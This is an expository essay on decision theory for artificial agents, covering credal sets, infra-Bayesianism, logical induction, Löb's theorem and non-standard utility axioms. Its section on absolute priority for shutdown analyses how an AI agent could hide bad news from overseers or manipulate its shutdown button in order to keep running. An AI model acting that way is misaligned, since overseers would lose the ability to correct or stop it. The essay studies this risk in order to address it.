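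Walley replied that complete ignorance is a trivial state and that nobody should expect to learn from it. A starting range of 0.01 to 0.99 narrows after three heads to between 0.88 and almost 1. This solves the problem, but the choice of 0.01 is arbitrary. Another reply is to discard distributions that made the evidence very unlikely. Gilboa and Schmeidler studied an extreme version of this rule, which keeps only the distributions that gave the observation its highest probability. It goes too far in this example, because a single head would make the agent certain that the coin favours heads.

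### Plans and later choices

In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga argued that credal sets lead to bad sequences of choices. In his example, an agent knows nothing about the bias of a coin. It is offered a bet that loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and then one that wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Each bet on its own may have an expected loss of $10, so the agent refuses both, even though together they pay $5 for certain.

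An agent that uses Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule and looks ahead will not refuse both bets. If it has accepted the first bet, accepting the second turns a possible loss into a certain gain, so it will accept. Knowing this, it accepts the first bet too. Elga later acknowledged that some decision rules for credal sets exclude refusing both.

Foresight is not enough in an example that Machina and Siniscalchi base on Ellsberg's urn.

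1. The agent can stop and take an even chance of $100, or it can continue.
2. If it continues, it learns whether the ball is yellow. A yellow ball pays $100.
3. If the ball is not yellow, the agent bets on red or on black for the same prize.

At the start, the best plan is to continue and bet on black, which wins with 60 balls and is worth 2/3. Continuing and betting on red is worth 1/3. But if the agent learns that the ball is not yellow and updates each distribution by Bayes' rule, the probability of red ranges from 1/3 to 1 and that of black from 0 to 2/3. The agent now prefers to bet on red. If it foresees this change, it stops at once and accepts a 1/2 chance of winning, even though the plan to continue and bet on black was worth 2/3.

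The economist Marciano Siniscalchi accepts this outcome. His agents choose the best plan they will actually carry out, as Gustafsson's sophisticated choosers do. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider instead fix one decision tree and permit only credal sets that cause no conflict in it. Their method is popular in financial economics and allows some preferences like Ellsberg's, but it excludes the credal set in this example.

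Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff change the way the agent updates. When their agent chooses between red and black, it takes into account what it would have received if the ball had been yellow, and so it keeps to its plan. I think this is the best of the three replies for an agent that has to plan far ahead. Oddly, though, two agents with the same evidence may bet differently because of a prize that neither can still win.

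### Worlds that are too large to be a hypothesis

Researchers in agent foundations use sets of distributions for a reason that concerns what a learner can be guaranteed to achieve. This differs from Ellsberg's urn, where using a set looks like a matter of taste.

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses and a probability for each. If the true description of the world is on the list, theorems show that the learner comes to predict well and, in suitable environments, to act well. The assumption that the list contains the truth is called realizability. When it fails, the learner can become confident in a false hypothesis. Suppose its only hypotheses are that a coin lands heads 20% of the time and that it lands heads 70% of the time, and exactly half of the first 100 tosses land heads. The odds in favour of the second hypothesis are then multiplied by about 800,000. The learner will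 pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, and if half of the tosses continue to land heads, it will lose 10 cents a toss on average.

Adding a third hypothesis would fix this example but would not work in general. The real world contains the agent itself and far more, so an agent cannot hold a complete description of the world and still have time to calculate with it.

The problem is worse when agents learn about each other. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class is often too complicated to belong to the class itself. If Alice's strategy is in the class, Bob's strategy for learning about her then has to be outside it, so Alice's assumption about Bob is false. The grain of truth problem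 is to find a natural, general class that includes the strategies for learning about its members. Hypothetical devices called reflective oracles have led to some progress, but the problem remains open.

### Infra-Bayesianism

In 2020 Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (Diffractor) proposed infra-Bayesianism as a way to learn without realizability. Its hypotheses need to describe only part of the world. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* gives the example of a sequence of bits in which every other bit is 0 and the rest follow no pattern simple enough to learn. The hypothesis "every other bit is 0" corresponds to the credal set of all distributions under which it is true. An agent that accepts this hypothesis can bet safely on half of the bits and assumes the worst about the others.

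Diffractor and Vanessa wanted agents to keep to their plans after an observation, and they could not find a good update rule for credal sets alone. They therefore added a number to each distribution. The basic object is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution over complete histories, λ is a scale factor, and b is an offset. The pair gives a payoff function f the value

λ · E_μ[f] + b

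A set of such pairs gives f the lowest value that any of its pairs does. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, set out the update. Let L be 1 for histories that fit what the agent has observed and 0 for all others, and let g be the payoff the agent gets from its plan. Then

(λμ, b) becomes (λμL, b + λ · E_μ[(1 − L) · g])

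The first part keeps only the histories that are still possible. The second adds to the offset what the agent would have expected from the histories that are no longer possible. Finally, the agent shifts and rescales all the pairs together, so that a constant payoff of 0 has the value 0 and a constant payoff of 1 has the value 1.

This update removes the conflict in the three-step version of Ellsberg's urn. Let y be the probability of yellow under one of the distributions, so black has probability 2/3 − y. When the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, the offset becomes y, because a yellow ball would have paid a utility of 1. A bet on red now has value 1/3 + y, which is 1/3 in the worst case. A bet on black has value (2/3 − y) + y, which is always 2/3. The agent therefore bets on black, as it planned. The rescaling does not affect this choice. If yellow had paid nothing, the offset would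 be 0 and the agent would bet on red, again as planned.

Bayes' rule returns when there is only one pair. Start with (μ, 0), and call the offset after the update c. The value of f is then E_μ[fL] + c. A constant payoff of 0 has the value c, and a constant payoff of 1 has the value μ(L) + c, where μ(L) is the probability of the observation. Subtracting c and dividing by μ(L) gives

E_μ[fL] / μ(L)

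which is the ordinary conditional expectation of f. With several pairs the offsets usually differ, so no single subtraction removes them all.

A drawback of this update is that the offset depends on g, so the agent must know its goals and its plan for the other branches before it can update. A Bayesian can update beliefs first and decide afterwards what to aim for.

### Guarantees for learners

The theory's main results so far concern regret, the amount by which a learner falls short of some standard. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and sees only the result of the arm it chose. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study a more general problem that includes bandits. Each hypothesis assigns every action a credal set of results, and an adversary chooses from that set in each round. Over T rounds,

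regret = T · V* − the expected total reward

where V* is the average reward that the best action guarantees under the true hypothesis. An agent that knew this hypothesis, but not the adversary's choices, could secure V* in every round.

This is a lower standard than the best action in hindsight. That standard would be unachievable here, because in some problems regret measured against it must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. The lower standard also makes the learner less pessimistic than it seems. Several hypotheses can be true at once. For example, "every other bit is 0" and "every bit is 0" can both be true. A learner with low regret under all of them does at least about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees.

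Appel and Kosoy prove that regret over T rounds need only grow like √T, apart from logarithmic factors, both when rewards and constraints are linear and when the agent moves between a limited number of states. After 10,000 rounds, a regret of √T is 100, an average of 0.01 per round. But their algorithm would take too long to run in practice.

Kosoy and Pathak found a case where a fast algorithm exists. The arms and the results are points in two balls, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the arm to the average result. Their learner uses an ellipsoid to record which combinations of arms and average results it has found to be possible. It picks the arm with the best worst case, giving less weight to dangers it has seen no sign of. It plays this arm until the results stray too far from the ellipsoid, then enlarges the ellipsoid and picks again. The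 learner is therefore optimistic about which hypothesis is true but pessimistic about what the adversary will do under it.

The running time is polynomial and the regret is again about √T, the best possible rate. The original proof gave a bound of T^(2/3), and the language model GPT-6 Astra improved it to √T. Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would also solve many other problems that have no known fast algorithm. This happens if the results lie in a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, instead of a ball, or if the arms form a general polytope. In these cases even an agent that knows the true hypothesis cannot quickly work out which arm is best.

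Both papers use ordinary credal sets without offsets. They support the idea of hypotheses that only partly describe the world, but do not test the update that distinguishes infra-Bayesianism from Walley's theory.

### A bandit with a trap

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learner. They checked that, with a single pair, it exactly matches a Bayesian learner, and then compared the two on a bandit with a trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent does not know which is which. The better arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000 if the world is risky, but not if it is safe. The Bayesian agent assigns a probability to the world being risky, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst. Both use ordinary probabilities for which arm is better.

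| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.65 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does much better than a Bayesian whose prior is badly wrong, and no better than one whose prior is right. When the world is mostly safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution makes it avoid the better arm even after it has learned which arm that is. Each choice of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to its regret, so a regret of 39.6 amounts to making that choice 99 times.

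The prior has to be very wrong for the Bayesian to fail. The reported regrets imply that the trap goes off in about 1% of pulls, for an average loss of 10 per pull. A Bayesian that assigns probability q to risky worlds expects 0.7 − 10q from the better arm and 0.3 from the other, so it avoids the better arm when q is above 4%. The experiment is good evidence that assuming the worst protects an agent from an overconfident prior, but a slightly less confident prior would also have protected it.

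The learner also works only for problems with few possible outcomes, few hypotheses and no states to move between. Aryal and colleagues add that their regret bounds still grow in proportion to T, unlike those of Appel and Kosoy.

### Newcomb's problem

Aryal and colleagues also tested their agent on Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that contains $1,000 and an opaque box that contains either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

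Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it brings about. It recommends taking both boxes, because their contents are already fixed and together they contain $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by what one should expect on learning that the agent performed it. It recommends taking only the opaque box, because agents who do so usually find $1 million.

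In Newcomb's problem, an agent that follows a simple worst-case rule takes both boxes, since the opaque one may be empty. Infra-Bayesianism avoids this with what Diffractor and Vanessa call the Nirvana trick. They describe the problem as two possible environments, one for each prediction, and add that an agent whose action contradicts the prediction receives an infinite reward. The worst environment is then always the one with the correct prediction, where the agent gets a million dollars for taking only the opaque box and $1,000 for taking both. So it takes only the opaque box, as an updateless agent would. One of the two later reported that the trick, though it looks contrived, follows naturally from a more elegant version of the mathematics.

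In the test by Aryal and colleagues, the transparent box contains $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the opaque box yields 10α on average and taking both yields 1 + 10(1 − α). The two are equal at α = 0.55. The agent took only the opaque box above this accuracy and both boxes below it, which is the best policy. However, it already knew the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and how the prediction depends on its policy, so it had nothing to learn. An agent with a single probability distribution could have used the same information to calculate each policy's average reward and choose the best.

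## Logical omniscience and uncertainty about mathematics

Every distribution in a credal set obeys the axioms of probability, which give every logical truth probability 1. An agent that obeys them therefore cannot be unsure about a distant digit of π. Someone who has not calculated the 87,653rd digit would sensibly give a 10% probability to its being a 7. The agent must assign the claim probability 1 if it is true, because it then follows from the axioms of arithmetic, and probability 0 if it is false. Philosophers call this built-in knowledge of all logical and mathematical truths logical omniscience.

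The usual defence of the axioms is a Dutch book argument. If someone sells a ticket on the digit for 10 cents, a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can make a guaranteed profit. The philosopher Ian Hacking replied in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967) that complying with the theory would mean calculating the digit even when this costs more than the prize.

### Early ways out

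Hacking proposed that people need to be certain of a logical truth only once they know it is one. On this view, a bookmaker who knows more mathematics can still beat them, but that doesn't show they are irrational, just as losing to someone with inside information wouldn't.

*Dealing With Logical Omniscience* describes the standard possible-worlds models, in which a statement's probability is the total probability of the worlds where it is true. A given number is prime in every possible world or in none, so "n is prime" cannot have a probability of 1/3. In 1975 the Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka suggested adding impossible worlds, which contain a contradiction the agent has not noticed. The number can then be prime in some worlds and not in others. But if every impossible world is allowed, the models no longer constrain what the agent believes.

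Daniel Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), showed that omniscience also causes trouble in empirical science. In 1915 Einstein supported general relativity with an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known for more than half a century. If the anomaly e already has probability 1, then P(h | e) = P(h) for any theory h, so e cannot support h. Garber argued that Einstein's confidence rose because he discovered that his theory entailed the anomaly, which a logically omniscient agent would have known from the start.

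Garber considered dropping the requirement that beliefs obey the probability axioms at every moment, and keeping it as a goal for the end of inquiry. He found that this leaves too few constraints to guide reasoning. Suppose an agent gives h a probability of 40% and "h and e" 30%, and then learns that h entails e. The two probabilities must now be equal, but the agent can set both to 30%, 40% or 50%, so the discovery can lower the probability of h, leave it unchanged or raise it. An agent could also be certain both that a program will output 0 and that it will output 1, until it runs the program.

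Garber instead kept the axioms but applied them to a small language in which "h entails e" is a single, unanalysed statement. He added one condition:

P(e | h and "h entails e") = 1

He proved that an agent can satisfy this and still be unsure of every such statement, except those in which a tautology would entail a contradiction. Suppose the agent gives h a probability of 20%, and thinks h has a 60% chance of entailing e if h is true and a 20% chance if h is false. Discovering the entailment then raises the probability of h to about 43%.

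Garber's condition does not determine these figures, though, and with different figures the discovery would count against Einstein. The agent must also still recognise every tautology, even though the truth table for a formula with 100 letters has 2¹⁰⁰ rows. According to *Confirming Mathematical Conjectures by Analogy* (2022), there is still no agreed solution.

### Beliefs as market prices

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues object that requiring certainty only after a proof is found doesn't settle what to believe before then. They propose a market in which every sentence has a price between 0 and 1 each day, and use that price as the sentence's probability. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.

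A slow theorem prover publishes a growing list of theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard theory of the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters. The traders are computer programs that read the prices and place orders. A trader's running time on day n must be at most some fixed power of n, such as n³ steps, and its orders must vary continuously with the prices.

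To value a trader's shares before anyone knows which sentences are true, Garrabrant and colleagues use worlds. A world makes each sentence true or false in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. Many of these worlds are impossible in Hintikka's sense, and new theorems gradually rule them out. A trader exploits the market if the set

{value of its holdings on day n in world W, for every n and every W not ruled out by day n}

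has a lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion is that no trader of this kind exploits the market, and a market that meets it is a logical inductor.

Suppose a share in "1 + 1 = 2" costs 50 cents every day. A trader that buys one share a day risks only what it spends before the proof appears, and afterwards gains 50 cents a day forever, so it exploits the market. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody can prove or refute. If A and B are two such sentences, ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents cost $5. Once "A or B" is a theorem, these shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining world.

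Garrabrant and colleagues describe the criterion as weaker than the Dutch book condition, because it protects only against bookmakers with limited computing time. It is stricter in another way. A distribution can obey the probability axioms and still give probability 0 to a sentence that is neither provable nor refutable. The criterion rules this out, because a trader in such a market could collect free shares in that sentence, which can never lose money and could be worth any amount.

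### A trader in digits of π

Let the nth sentence be "the Ack(n, n)th digit of π is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function. Ack(3, 3) is only 61, but nobody could write out Ack(4, 4) in full. The nth digit of π would be a poor example because a trader has time to calculate it on day n. Assume the Ackermann digits look random to every trader, so no rule available to a trader picks out sevens more or less often than one time in ten.

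Now suppose the price of the nth sentence on day n keeps falling to 8 cents or less. One trader could respond as follows.

1. It buys a whole share at 8 cents or less, nothing at 9 cents or more, and a fraction in between.
2. It never holds more than one share in total whose outcome it has not yet confirmed. If it has reached this limit, it waits.
3. When it confirms that the theorem prover has settled a digit, it can buy again.

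After buying 1,000 shares, the trader has paid at most $90 and received about $100. Its profit keeps growing, and it always has less than a dollar at stake in unsettled shares, so it exploits the market. The price in a logical inductor can therefore fall to 8 cents only finitely often. A similar trader that sells shares prevents the price from staying too high, and other traders use thresholds closer to 10 cents, so the price converges to 10 cents.

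More generally, if the market prices infinitely many provable or refutable sentences in a quickly computable sequence at about 80 cents, then about 80% of them are true, provided that the fraction of true sentences converges. It may not converge. Suppose the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and a separate unpredictable digit determines whether each block's sentences are all true or all false. A price of 50 cents is then reasonable for every sentence, but at the end of a true block, more than 90% of the sentences so far are true, so the market appears badly calibrated.

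### How the algorithm works

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one from three subroutines.

The market maker looks for prices at which a given trader cannot gain. One can define an adjustment that raises the price of whatever the trader would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell, keeping all prices between 0 and 1. Because the trader's orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot profit in any world. An approximation is enough, so the algorithm tries rational prices until it finds some at which the trader's gain on day n is at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars.

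The budgeter scales down a trader's orders so that it can never lose more than b dollars. The trading firm then combines all the traders into one, bringing in trader k on day k and weighting its b-dollar version by 2^(−k−b). The weighted budgets add up to $2, so the firm can lose at most $2.

Each day the market maker sets prices that limit the firm's gain, so its total gain stays below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar. The firm holds a fixed fraction of each trader's position, so if any trader could exploit the market, the firm could too. Because the firm's total gain is bounded, no trader can exploit the market.

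Garrabrant and colleagues give no exact running time for their algorithm, because the time depends on the order in which it lists traders and prices. They call the running time abysmal and do not intend the algorithm for practical use.

### What the criterion implies

The price of every sentence converges. The limiting prices satisfy the probability axioms and give every theorem probability 1, so logical omniscience returns in the limit. Sentences that the theory can neither prove nor refute have limiting prices strictly between 0 and 1.

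Logical inductors can become confident in theorems before finding proofs of them. If a program can quickly write down a sequence of theorems, the probability that a logical inductor assigns to the nth theorem on day n approaches 1, however long the theorem's proof. This is stronger than eventually assigning probability 1 to every theorem, which a program could do by starting every sentence at probability 0 and raising it to 1 whenever it found a proof.

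Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2. Nobody can prove this in general, but one can prove it for any single input by running the program. The market eventually prices the statement that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on the nth input near $1 by day n, perhaps long before anyone could finish running the program on that input. The separate prices of "it outputs 0", "it outputs 1" and "it outputs 2" also come to add up to about $1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after checking enough of them.

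The method does not rely on realizability, because no trader needs a complete description of mathematics. For example, a trader can profit when a sentence and its double negation are priced differently, without interpreting the sentence.

For arithmetic, logical induction replaces the axiom of logical omniscience in the strict sense. The market's prices must be computable, and no computable rule assigns 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic and 0 to every sentence it refutes. The market is therefore not logically omniscient on any day.

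### Löb's theorem

An agent might want proofs rather than probabilities before it hands control to a successor, but a theorem Martin Löb proved in 1955 limits what the agent can prove. Let T be a consistent theory that includes ordinary arithmetic. If T proves "if A is provable in T, then A", then T proves A. Taking A to be 0 = 1 gives Gödel's result that T cannot prove its own consistency.

The proof resembles Curry's paradox. Assume that T proves "if A is provable, then A". By a method of Gödel's, there is a sentence K that is equivalent in T to "if K is provable, then A". One can then argue inside T:

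1. Suppose K is provable. Then "if K is provable, then A" is also provable.
2. If K is provable, then "K is provable" is provable too, because one can check the proof.
3. So A is provable, and by the assumption A is true.
4. This shows that if K is provable, then A. That is K itself, so K is now proved.
5. Since K is provable, A follows.

Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove in a theory T that an action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It wants to prove that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this about a particular action only if it can already prove that the action is safe, so it would have to work through the successor's decisions in advance, which defeats the purpose of building it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle in 2013. The agent can approve a successor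 with a weaker theory, but then each generation can prove less than the one before.

Löb's theorem can also help agents cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. FairBot is a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. If there is a proof that two FairBots cooperate with each other, both will find it and cooperate. The FairBots can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem there is a proof that they cooperate, and they therefore do. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that FairBot either finds a proof within its search limit or doesn't, and presents logical induction as one way to assign intermediate probabilities.

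### Trusting later beliefs

Logical inductors obtain a probabilistic form of self-trust. Roughly,

P_now(A | P_later(A) > p) ≥ p

with an error that vanishes over time. If a logical inductor learned that it would later give A more than 95%, it would give A at least about 95% now. Its present probability for A also approaches the average of the probabilities it expects to have later.

The exact theorem uses a gradual threshold instead of a sharp one because of self-referential sentences. Suppose A means "the later price of A will be below 50 cents". If the later price is exactly 50 cents, A is false, so an agent that knew the exact price should not defer to it. A logical inductor gives A a probability near 0 given that the later price is exactly 50 cents, but about 50% given only that it will be very close to 50 cents. When a similar sentence is about the current day's price, that price converges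 to the threshold. Without the continuity requirement, there might be no stable price, since traders could all buy just below 50 cents and sell at 50 cents or above.

This does not contradict Löb's theorem, because the inductor never proves that its later beliefs are correct. Its confidence that Peano arithmetic is consistent is limited in a similar way. For any computable function f, it becomes nearly certain by day n that Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols. But the probability it assigns to Peano arithmetic being consistent stays below 1 even in the limit.

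The theorem also covers only the inductor's own later prices. It does not give an agent a reason to trust a successor with a different design, or show that a successor with accurate beliefs will act well.

### Finite times and decisions

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a market that is a logical inductor remains one if someone changes its prices on a finite number of days, for example by setting every price to 0 on day 23. The logical induction criterion therefore guarantees nothing about the prices on any particular day.

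There is also no computable function that gives, for every provable sentence and every margin, a day after which the price stays within that margin of $1. With such a function, one could find out whether any sentence is provable by searching for either a proof or a price outside a margin after the given day. An unprovable sentence would eventually have such a price, because its limiting price is below $1. But no algorithm can decide which sentences of arithmetic are provable. Useful bounds would therefore have to apply to restricted classes of sentences.

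Some desirable properties are also unattainable. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that no computable method can both obey the probability axioms in the limit and approach certainty about every true general law of arithmetic as it checks more instances. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) presents further limits on computable inductive logics. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) cites logical induction but uses reflective oracles, which have also helped with the grain of truth problem.

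Logical induction also lacks an accepted decision theory. The algorithm does not choose which questions are worth its computing time. An agent that used it to choose actions would also have to estimate what would happen if it did something that it will not in fact do. The obvious estimate is a conditional probability,

P(result | action) = P(result and action) / P(action)

If the agent is nearly certain that it will not take the action, both prices on the right are close to 0, and their ratio can be almost anything. The agent might then avoid a good action because of a bad estimate and never get the evidence that would correct it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls logical induction an early attempt to extend ideal prediction to mathematical uncertainty.

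## Further axioms of agency that could be given up

Some theorists have also given up continuity or transitivity, the other two axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Savage's framework also assumes that the agent has a fixed list of states and outcomes and that it has no beliefs about its own acts, though he did not list either assumption as an axiom.

### Continuity

The continuity axiom requires that if A ≼ B ≼ C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be death, B the agent's present situation, and C the same situation with an extra $10. An agent that refuses any risk of death for $10 violates the axiom. For this agent, a gamble between A and C is worse than B if it carries any risk of death and better if it carries none, so no such gamble is exactly as good as B.

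Few people really have such preferences. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people who say they do would still cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. Moral rules are a better reason to doubt the axiom. Many ethical theories include a duty that no amount of lesser benefits can outweigh, but under continuity any benefit justifies a small enough risk of breaking that duty.

In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner worked out what remains of expected utility theory without the continuity axiom. An agent that satisfies the other three axioms has utility functions ranked by priority. It ranks lotteries by the expected value of the first function, uses the second only to break ties in the first, and so on. Theorists call this lexicographic utility because dictionaries order words the same way, letter by letter. In the example, the first function could be 1 for being alive and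 0 for being dead, and the second could count money.

A list with only one utility function gives back expected utility theory, so consistency is not in doubt. The agent keeps completeness, transitivity and independence, so Gustafsson's money pumps for those axioms do not work against it, and his argument for continuity falls just short of a money pump. Giving up continuity therefore leaves an agent less exposed to money pumps than giving up any of the other three axioms.

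### Absolute priority for shutdown

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) apply lexicographic utility to the shutdown problem. They first consider an agent with a single utility function that includes a bonus for obeying an instruction to shut down or to keep running. If the bonus is 100 and each completed task is worth 40, the agent will give up two tasks to obey, but not three. A larger bonus only raises the number of tasks it will give up. An infinite bonus makes the agent useless, because every obedient plan then has the same infinite value, however badly the agent does its work.

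Using two levels solves this problem. The function at the first level is 1 if the agent obeys the instruction and 0 if it does not, and the function at the second level measures the agent's work. The agent then shuts down when told to, no matter how many tasks remain, and works as well as it can when told to continue.

The usual objection to lexicographic utility is that the lower levels almost never matter, because they only break exact ties. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot whose first priority is not to kill. It may refuse to drive anywhere to fetch coffee, because every car journey has some chance of killing someone. They reply that a shutdown instruction is much clearer than a ban on killing, and that people can make shutdown safe in advance, as they do by keeping a qualified pilot on a plane with an autopilot.

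This reply works for an agent that has just received an instruction and is certain it can obey, but not for one that may receive an instruction tomorrow. If inspecting its off switch would raise the probability that it obeys from 99.9999% to 99.99991%, the agent must inspect the switch before doing any work, and perhaps then inspect it again. Its designers could tell it to treat all probabilities of 99.9% or more as equal, but then it would violate independence. Suppose plan X makes obedience certain, and plan Y makes it 99.9% likely but gets more work done. The agent prefers Y. If each plan is mixed with a 50% chance of certain disobedience, the probabilities of obedience fall to 50% for X and 49.95% for Y. Both are below the threshold, so the agent now prefers the mixture with X.

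A second difficulty is that the agent may influence what people ask for. It scores 1 on the first level whether it continues when told to continue or stops when told to stop, so the second level decides between these outcomes. An agent that keeps running usually gets more done, so it has a reason to hide bad news from anyone who might tell it to stop. Benavoli and colleagues treat the instruction as given, and acknowledge that they leave out time, including the possibility that an agent accepts a loss now to be able to manipulate its shutdown button later. Thorstad similarly argues that Thornley's theorem covers only agents that nobody has asked to shut down, and that an agent that cares about human preferences would treat an actual request differently. That may be true, but it doesn't settle what the agent does before the request.

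Benavoli and colleagues also argue that AI systems should allow for gaps in human preferences. Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, and usually require a choice every time. Suppose somebody has to choose repeatedly between the bright, noisy flat and the dark, quiet one. They pick the bright flat whenever they give light more than half the weight, and that weight may vary from day to day. A robot that assumes they have a single utility function will treat their changing choices as mistakes. If the robot is also certain of its estimate of what they want, it will not let them overrule it, because it expects them to do so wrongly some of the time.

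If people could answer that they cannot compare the flats, the apparent mistakes would disappear. This is a good reason to let them say so, but it is not evidence that they have gaps in their preferences, because the argument assumes from the start that people have several competing utility functions. Part of the problem can also be solved another way, since a robot that tracks its uncertainty about a person's utilities may defer to that person even if it interprets some of their choices as mistakes.

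### Transitivity

Transitivity is the axiom that if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C. In *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, the decision theorist Peter Fishburn (1988) describes an employee who can choose among five chances of a pay rise: 6% with probability 0.90, 7% with 0.80, 8% with 0.72, 9% with 0.66, and 10% with 0.61. The employee might prefer each to the next, because one more percentage point isn't worth the lower chance of getting anything. But they might also prefer the last to the first, because 10% is a much bigger rise than 6%.

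Such cycles can be systematic. In 1954 Kenneth May asked 62 students to choose between pairs of imaginary spouses who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Seventeen of them chose in a cycle, and all seventeen cycles ran in the same direction, whereas random errors would have produced cycles in both directions. These students apparently chose whoever was better on two of the three criteria.

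The philosopher Larry Temkin offers a stronger reason to doubt the axiom. Two years of torture seem better than four years of slightly milder torture, which seem better than eight years of something slightly milder still. After enough steps, the pain is no worse than an extra mosquito bite every month of an extremely long life. But nearly everyone would choose the mosquito bites over the torture. Temkin explains this by arguing that what matters about an option depends on what one compares it with. In his view, duration matters most when two pains are similarly intense, but intensity matters more when they are very different.

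Someone who wants to keep transitivity has to reject one of these judgements. They could say that enough mosquito bites are worse than torture, and that people cannot imagine such long lives well enough to judge. They could also give severe pain lexicographic priority over mild pain. But then, at some point in the series, any amount of one pain would be better than a short period of a barely worse one, which is hard to believe.

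Fishburn's replacement for utility is a function φ that compares two options at a time. The agent prefers lottery p to lottery q exactly when φ(p, q) is positive, where

φ(p, q) = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ qⱼ φ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

and φ(xᵢ, xⱼ) = −φ(xⱼ, xᵢ). If φ(xᵢ, xⱼ) is always u(xᵢ) − u(xⱼ), this is expected utility theory, which is how one recovers the old theory. In general, the agent may violate both transitivity and independence.

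Take Gustafsson's academic, who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A, and let φ(A, B) = 1, φ(B, C) = 2 and φ(C, A) = 3. Each contract is worse than another, so there is no best one. But consider a lottery p that gives A with probability 1/3, B with 1/2 and C with 1/6. Then

φ(p, A) = 1/2 × (−1) + 1/6 × 3 = 0

and φ(p, B) and φ(p, C) are also 0, so no contract, and no lottery over the contracts, is better than p. There is always such a maximal lottery when the options are finitely many. As *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) explains, this follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem: if φ is the table of payoffs for a game between two players, a maximal lottery is a strategy that never loses on average. *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (2026) points out that Hugo Sonnenschein had proved the existence of best lotteries in 1971 for an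 even wider class of intransitive preferences.

### Why cycles are harder to defend than gaps

Fishburn used maximal lotteries to answer the charge that agents with cyclic preferences have no basis for choice. But the lottery is the best option only before the draw. If the academic draws contract A, they would rather have C.

Fishburn also replied that it is hard to imagine a sensible person playing along with a money pump after understanding it. That was a fair answer to the traditional version, but not to the one in which the dean first offers to let the academic keep A for a small payment, then offers B, and then C. In that version, the academic pays because they understand what will happen. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* extends it so that the academic pays over a million dollars at the first offer. Lotteries don't help, because at the last offer the academic prefers C to any lottery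 between C and A.

Agents with preference gaps could escape money pumps by never choosing anything worse than an option they had turned down. This policy would also save the academic's money. After refusing the first two offers, the academic has turned down B, which they prefer to C, so the policy forbids C and they keep A for free. But they also prefer C to A, so following the policy means acting against a preference, which takes the full-blown resoluteness that Gustafsson criticises. Agents with gaps don't need this resoluteness, because for them the policy only settles choices between options they do not rank. The proof of this uses transitivity, which cyclic preferences violate.

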